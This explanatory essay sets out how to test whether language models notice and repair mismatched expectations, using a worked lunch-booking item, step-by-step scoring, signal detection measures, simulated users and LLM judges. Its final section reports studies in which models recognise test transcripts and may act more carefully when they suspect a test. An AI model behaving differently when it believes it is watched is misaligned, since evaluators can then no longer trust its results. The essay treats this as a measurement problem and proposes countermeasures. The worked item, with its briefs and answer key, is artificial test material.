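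Twelve non-autistic people at a US university tried the system. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 5.83 to the statement that it helped them recognise differences in communication style, and 5.58 to the statement that it would influence how they talked to autistic people. When a similar situation came up again, most chose the clearest message and could explain why. But the study had no control group or test beforehand, and it didn't check whether participants later understood autistic people better or were easier for autistic people to understand.

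The simulation did not always work. Several participants didn't find the supposedly blunt remarks blunt, and were puzzled when the system offered them replies such as "What's with the attitude?" The character once offered to share its experiences, calling them interesting, and then said they weren't interesting. Some emojis that were meant to confuse the character also confused the participants.

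A few participants also formed a lower opinion of autistic people's abilities. One thought the character's comprehension was "a bit below average" because it took common metaphors literally, and others doubted that anyone could misread a thumbs-up. The autistic advisers had already considered examples like these, and pointed out that a simple emoji can be confusing in some contexts. Participants who knew little about autism tended to trust the simulation, so they would have had trouble noticing where it was wrong.

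## How should a test of resolving mismatched expectations be built?

Russell and Schober created misunderstandings by giving conversation partners different goals. Researchers can test a language model the same way, by giving an assistant and its user private briefs that differ on one point and observing what they do. The test item, four-step scoring and follow-up questions below are new, untested proposals. The formulas and most of the safeguards come from published work.

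The closest precedent is *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). In its opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it." The lead means Lua-Torch, which an old codebase uses, but the engineer spends the week on the modern PyTorch. For each of the 300 test conversations, GPT-5.4 invented two people with private aims and assumptions, planted disagreements between them, and wrote a conversation in which they never discuss those disagreements openly. The tested models only read the finished conversations, whereas a model that takes part in a conversation can also ask questions.

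### A worked test item

Dana asks an assistant to book lunch for "the team". She means the six permanent staff, but the company directory also counts eight contractors.

| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| User's private brief | You want lunch for the team on Thursday at 12.30. The team is the six permanent staff, including you. The contractors have their own lunch next month. Answer questions truthfully, but don't explain "team" unless the assistant brings it up. |
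| Assistant's private brief | You book tables and send invitations for staff. The directory lists 14 people in Dana's team, of whom six are permanent staff and eight are contractors. |
| Opening request | Dana asks for lunch for the team on Thursday at 12.30. |
| Cue | In her next message, Dana asks for somewhere by the river and mentions that they are all going in two cars. |
| Correct result | A table for six, with invitations to the permanent staff only |
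| Matched version | Nothing changes except the directory, which lists only the six permanent staff. |

Two ordinary cars hold ten people at most, so the cue suggests that 14 is wrong. The assistant still can't tell who is coming, and the cars might be unusually large, so it has to ask. In the matched version, six people fit easily, so the assistant has no reason to doubt the directory. Dana's first two messages are the same in both versions, so a model that reacts only to the word "team" or to the cars will behave the same way in both.

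A model could still do well by asking whenever the directory lists 14 people. A second pair of versions prevents this by having Dana mean all 14 people and mention that they will fill a 14-seat minibus.

| | Dana means six and mentions two cars | Dana means 14 and mentions a full minibus |
|---|---|---|
| Directory lists six | No gap | Gap |
| Directory lists 14 | Gap | No gap |

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used sets of four like this to test whether models act at the right times. One set paired each of two tools, a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier, with a very dry room and a dangerously wet one. Each case required the same knowledge about the tools, and only the state of the room changed the answer. *Pardon?* (2026) describes simpler pairs, in which models were given a recording either intact or with the part containing the answer masked. In one case,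 models that could answer the intact version made up a city when its name was masked.

A full test would need many items, covering more than ambiguous words. Differences over what a term meant made up only 24.2% of the disagreements in Liu and colleagues' test. Others concerned scope, procedure or what people took for granted. Abbaschian's eleven mechanisms could help test writers cover a wider range.

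Language models could help draft the items. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) found in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation* that models were good at proposing alternative wordings and interpretations, but less good at judging them by theoretical measures. A model might therefore suggest words that colleagues use differently, while people decide whether a cue exposes the difference. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) describes a benchmark that labels each item by whether the intended meaning can be recovered from the description. Dana's item would need such a label too, because without the cars nothing in the conversation would point to a gap. People should also play the assistant, because a model's failure on an item means little if most people fail it too.

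### Scoring four steps

An assistant can fail at several points between Dana's remark about the cars and a correct booking, so each step gets its own score.

| Step | Earns the point | Does not earn the point |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Raising a doubt about the guests before booking | Booking a table for 14 straight away |
| Locating | Asking whom "the team" includes | Asking Dana to clarify her request |
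| Repairing | Changing the guest list to the six permanent staff | Thanking Dana for explaining but inviting all 14 |
| Checking | Reading back the six names, so that Dana can object | Replying "Got it" |

Suppose that in 100 mismatched conversations, a model raises a doubt in 60, locates the problem in 45, repairs it in 36 and checks the repair in 18. Dividing each figure by the one before gives success rates of 60%, 75%, 80% and 50% for the four steps. A single score of 18% would not show that the model is fairly good at repairing problems it has located, or that its most common failure is never raising a doubt.

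The scorer should also record who did each step. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes grading benchmarks partly on whether they measure how the work of repair is shared. If the assistant announces that it has booked for 14 and the lunch booking is fixed because Dana objects, the scorer should record that Dana noticed the problem.

The test should give no credit for phrases that only sound like repair. The scoring instructions in *Communicating about Space* (2026) tell the judge to assess the whole conversation and not to score isolated phrases such as "let me revisit". Here, the assistant has to change the guest list to earn credit.

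### What each side believes afterwards

The main outcome should be whether the booking matches what Dana expects, because she may be pleased with the assistant even if it has invited eight people too many, which she won't find out until Thursday. After the conversation, she and the assistant separately answer the same multiple-choice questions, such as how many people the table is for and whether the contractors are invited. The assistant answers in a copy of the conversation, so the questions can't prompt it to correct the original.

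This adapts the method of Liu and colleagues, who count a disagreement when two people independently choose different answers. They tried it after 18 real meetings with 43 participants. Questions from a small model they had trained for this revealed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that participants accepted as genuine and had not already discussed. A forced choice can also create a disagreement by making people decide something neither had thought about, so Dana's questions should include the option "We didn't settle this."

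An automatic check of the booking is useful but can be too strict. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people role-played customers of an AI assistant and judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful. They may have missed some errors, but the check could not distinguish partial from complete success or recognise a correct refusal. Test writers should therefore list every acceptable result in advance.

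A test can check whether the repair lasts by adding one more request. In the Map Task, partners who had resolved a confusion over a duplicated landmark often lost that agreement later. Dana could end by asking the assistant to send the menu to the team, and the list of recipients would show which meaning of "team" the assistant was using.

### Why counting questions misleads

The test should include matched conversations as well as mismatched ones, to show how often a model asks who is coming when there is no mismatch to resolve. Suppose one model asks this in 70 of 100 mismatched conversations and 40 of 100 matched ones, while a second model asks in 60 mismatched conversations and only 10 matched ones. The first model asks more often in mismatched conversations, but much of its asking has nothing to do with the mismatch.

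Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the general readiness to respond. It assumes that each conversation gives the model some amount of evidence of a gap, and that the model asks when the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence varies from one conversation to the next, following a bell curve for matched conversations and another, further along the scale, for mismatched ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

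d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of mismatched conversations in which the model asks, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of matched ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, because half the curve lies below its centre. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the model is to ask:

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A positive c means the model is reluctant, and a negative one means it asks readily.

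| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Asks when there is a gap (H) | 70% | 60% |
| Asks when there is no gap (F) | 40% | 10% |
| z(H) | 0.5244 | 0.2533 |
| z(F) | −0.2533 | −1.2816 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.78 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.14 | 0.51 |

The second model is about twice as sensitive, although it finds fewer of the gaps. If it lowered its threshold until it also asked in 40% of matched conversations, the formula predicts it would ask in 90% of mismatched ones.

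With 100 conversations of each kind, these estimates are still rough. The difference between the two models is 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.3, and the interval would be wider if the conversations came from only a few items. The formula fails when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of responses and 1 to the number of cases. A model that asks in all 100 conversations then has a rate of 100.5 / 101, or 99.5%.

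Accuracy alone can hide such differences. Dong and colleagues tested two small models on when to use a software tool. Gemma-2-9b scored 65% and Phi-3.5-mini 64%, averaged over cases that called for the tool and cases that did not. But the models need opposite corrections, because Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

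### Do models ask when they are unsure?

A high d′ shows that a model asks in the right conversations, but not why. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) compared models' questions with the models' uncertainty. It used recordings of a game in which a person described one of three grids of coloured squares. The model saw the grids and the description, and had to choose the right grid.

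The researchers first had each model answer every round five times. They took its most common answer and measured its confidence by how often it gave that answer. They then told the model to ask a question if it was unsure. The table covers 481 rounds.

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without asking | 91% | 77% | 53% |
| Average confidence | 99% | 91% | 88% |
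| Rounds in which it asked | 13% | 24% | 0% |
| Earlier accuracy on the rounds it asked about | 71% | 78% | – |
| Earlier confidence on the rounds it asked about | 96% | 87% | – |

GPT-5-mini tended to ask about rounds it had found difficult. The larger Qwen model was slightly less confident about the rounds it asked about, but no less accurate on them. The smaller Qwen model never asked, although it was wrong almost half the time.

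Counting each wrong answer in the first experiment as a case where the model should ask gives a rough d′. GPT-5-mini asked in roughly 42% of the rounds it had got wrong and 10% of those it had got right, for a d′ of about 1.1. The larger Qwen model asked in about 23% and 24%, for a d′ of about zero. On the complete set of games, its d′ is about 0.3. It asked nearly twice as often as GPT-5-mini, but whether it asked had little to do with whether it had been wrong.

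Ali and colleagues also had one of their team read the 116 questions that the larger Qwen model asked, and only 42% were relevant to the task. When the speaker described a grid's middle square as dark purple, for example, the model asked, "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?" The researcher then answered the relevant questions and reworded the description when a question was irrelevant. Accuracy on these rounds fell from 78% to 74%. That is only four more mistakes and could be chance, but the replies clearly didn't help much. Of the four steps, the model failed at locating the problem and at repairing it.

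One drawback of using the game to test clarification is that a model can misjudge a colour even when the description is clear, and no answer from the speaker can correct that. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human listeners, who were right 94% of the time on these rounds, could talk freely with the same partner over 60 rounds.

Other models have asked better questions. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models placed puzzle pieces and named the easily confused piece in almost all their clarification questions. All three models asked more often when their belief was spread over more pieces. But this spread only weakly predicted their mistakes, so even a model that asks whenever it is unsure will fail to catch many of them.

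### How much asking is right?

No test can set one correct number of questions, because the right number depends on the situation. Someone booking a flight may welcome a question that would irritate someone choosing a film. A test can measure sensitivity separately from readiness to ask, and researchers can then work out which level of readiness suits each situation.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 conversations contain a gap, each unnecessary question causes one unit of trouble, and a question always resolves a gap. The table shows the total trouble for the two models above, depending on how much trouble a missed gap causes.

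| How the model behaves | A missed gap costs 5 | A missed gap costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 50 | 500 |
| Always asks | 90 | 90 |
| First model (70% and 40%) | 51 | 186 |
| Second model (60% and 10%) | 29 | 209 |
| Second model with a lower threshold (90% and 40%) | 41 | 86 |

When mistakes do little harm, the second model is best as it is. When they do serious harm, it does worse than the first model because it misses one more gap. Lowering its threshold then makes it the best choice, though only slightly better than a model that always asks.

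Dong and colleagues found that developers can adjust how readily a model acts without significantly changing its sensitivity. They did this in several models by altering the models' internal activity or training them further. The main test used yes-or-no questions about tools, so the method might work less well for questions in a conversation.

The lunch item can vary both the stakes and the user. In a low-stakes version, Dana can change the booking free of charge until noon on the day. In a high-stakes version, the restaurant takes a non-refundable deposit of £40 a head. Dana's brief can also describe her as happy to answer questions, or as in a meeting with time for only one. The assistant must be told these details so that it can adapt to them. A good assistant should have a lower c when the deposit is at stake and a higher c when Dana is busy, but its d′ should stay about the same. Build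 What I Mean tests something simpler, because its points penalty for each question is the same for every user.

Some benchmarks already vary the user in this way. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) describes one in which simulated users make mistakes, change their minds and lose patience, and each interaction has an explicit cost. The benchmark in *The First Step of Decision Making* keeps the user's intention fixed and varies how complete and reliable the answers to questions are. For example, Dana might reply "just the usual people", which would show whether the assistant asks again.

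### Simulated users

Running thousands of conversations with people is expensive, so a language model usually plays the user. To test how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues had 451 people take the simulated user's place in 165 customer-service tasks with the same assistant, GPT-5.2. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models among the 31 simulators overstated how well the assistant did with people.

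Simulated users were more polite than people and gave more information at once. When GPT-4o simulated users, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar gap in search conversations, where simulated users averaged 37.5 words per message and real ones 12.8.

Better instructions don't easily fix this. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings, some features became more humanlike, but overall resemblance to humans fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. In *AutoSim*, changing the model's weights closed the gap, but even showing it real messages did not.

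The simulator would ruin the lunch item if it mentioned "the six permanent staff" in its first message. The test should therefore script Dana's first two messages and let the simulator write only her later replies. If the assistant asks who is coming before Dana mentions the cars, she answers, and the question counts regardless of the version.

The simulator also needs a rule for how Dana responds when the assistant mentions a table for 14. If she never objects, like the users in the split-request experiments, the task is too hard. If she always does, the assistant doesn't have to notice the misunderstanding itself. Real people would sometimes overlook the number, so researchers could measure how often people object and have the simulator object at the same rate.

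Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of assistants holds. Their participants followed instructions about an imaginary customer, so they may have cared less about the outcome than real customers would.

### Language models as judges

A program can score the guest list, but noticing, locating and checking can only be scored by reading the conversation. Researchers often use a language model for this, and the evidence on how well it works is mixed.

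In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) had models compare phone calls about flight bookings and pick the one in which the agent had done the task better. No model did better than always picking the shorter call, which was right 65.0% of the time, while individual human raters agreed with the others 84.2% of the time. The judges were fairly small open models, but Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, has also had trouble judging conversation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), its ratings of intentionality and style correlated with human ratings at only 0.34 and 0.35, on 50 samples.

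*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.82, between a model's judgements and people's ratings for answers to incomplete questions about images. However, the people in that study rated how appropriate the model's judgements were, so seeing those judgements may have influenced their ratings.

Judges also need the speakers' private information. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) reports a test on feedback about people's performances, in which a model recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of 14 indirect ones. The human annotators knew what each speaker privately thought, so they could tell that "It was interesting" was a criticism when the speaker had rated the performance 0 out of 3. The model was given only the words. A judge of the lunch item should therefore see both private briefs. It should also answer narrow questions, such as whether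 the assistant asked whom the team includes, rather than rate how well the conversation went.

Before using a judge, researchers can try it on conversations with known outcomes, as *SIT-Eval* (2026) describes for AI tutors. They can then correct for the errors that remain. Let θ be the true success rate, q₁ the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of real failures that it rejects. The judge will report a success rate of

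p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate q₀ and q₁ from a sample that both people and the judge have scored. Suppose an assistant locates the mismatch in expectations in 40% of conversations, and the judge accepts 90% of successes (q₁) and rejects 80% of failures (q₀). The judge will then accept 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48% of conversations. The correction gives (0.48 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.4, which is the true rate.

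In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) warns against using the same correction for every model. A second assistant might also succeed 40% of the time but write so smoothly that the judge rejects only 60% of its failures. The judge would then report a 60% success rate, which the first assistant's correction would change to 57%. The second assistant would look 17 points better, though the two are equally good. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, sharing a correction made the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. Each model under test therefore needs its own sample scored by people.

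### Written questions about other minds

It would be much easier to describe Dana's situation in a paragraph and ask the model whom she means. Many tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, take this form. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether better scores on such tests lead to better conversations in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* They took GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, applied methods that raise these scores, and then had the models help users with mathematics, code, documents and emotional support.

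None of the methods significantly improved results on the practical tasks. On a set of school and university questions, the best version of GPT-4o gained a quarter of a point, and one version of Llama lost 1.76 points. GPT-4o got significantly better ratings for emotional support, but when 100 people compared the models' replies, the improvements were often too small for them to notice. The practical tasks relied on simulated users, so this evidence has the weakness just described.

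A model may also correctly infer what its partner thinks but fail to act on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes literal theory of mind (predicting what another agent will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting to that prediction). It compares models to a player who correctly predicts "rock" and plays scissors anyway. In the lunch item, a model that can explain afterwards that Dana meant only permanent staff should get no credit if it has already invited the contractors.

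### Models that recognise a test

An assistant that suspects a test may be more careful than it would be in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

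*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that test prompts could also be distinguished from real ones using the internal activity of all six models examined. Neither result shows that the models behaved differently because of this difference. Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit on how well models would recognise tests without being asked, and recommend publishing a benchmark's detectability along with its results.

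The matched versions offer some protection. If suspicion makes a model ask more in every conversation, its hits and false alarms will both rise, which affects c much more than d′. But the mismatched versions may look more like tests. A model might spot the conflict between 14 names and two cars, guess that someone planted it, and ask for that reason. Researchers should therefore measure separately how easily models recognize the matched and mismatched versions as tests. They can also place the cue among other everyday details and give the assistant several ordinary jobs before the lunch task.

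Existing chat logs would avoid the problem, but they don't record what each user meant. Researchers could ask willing users of a real assistant a few multiple-choice questions just after it books something for them. This method would not let researchers create a mismatch on purpose or compare matched versions, but it would let them see whether the assistants that do well with Dana also surprise real users less often.
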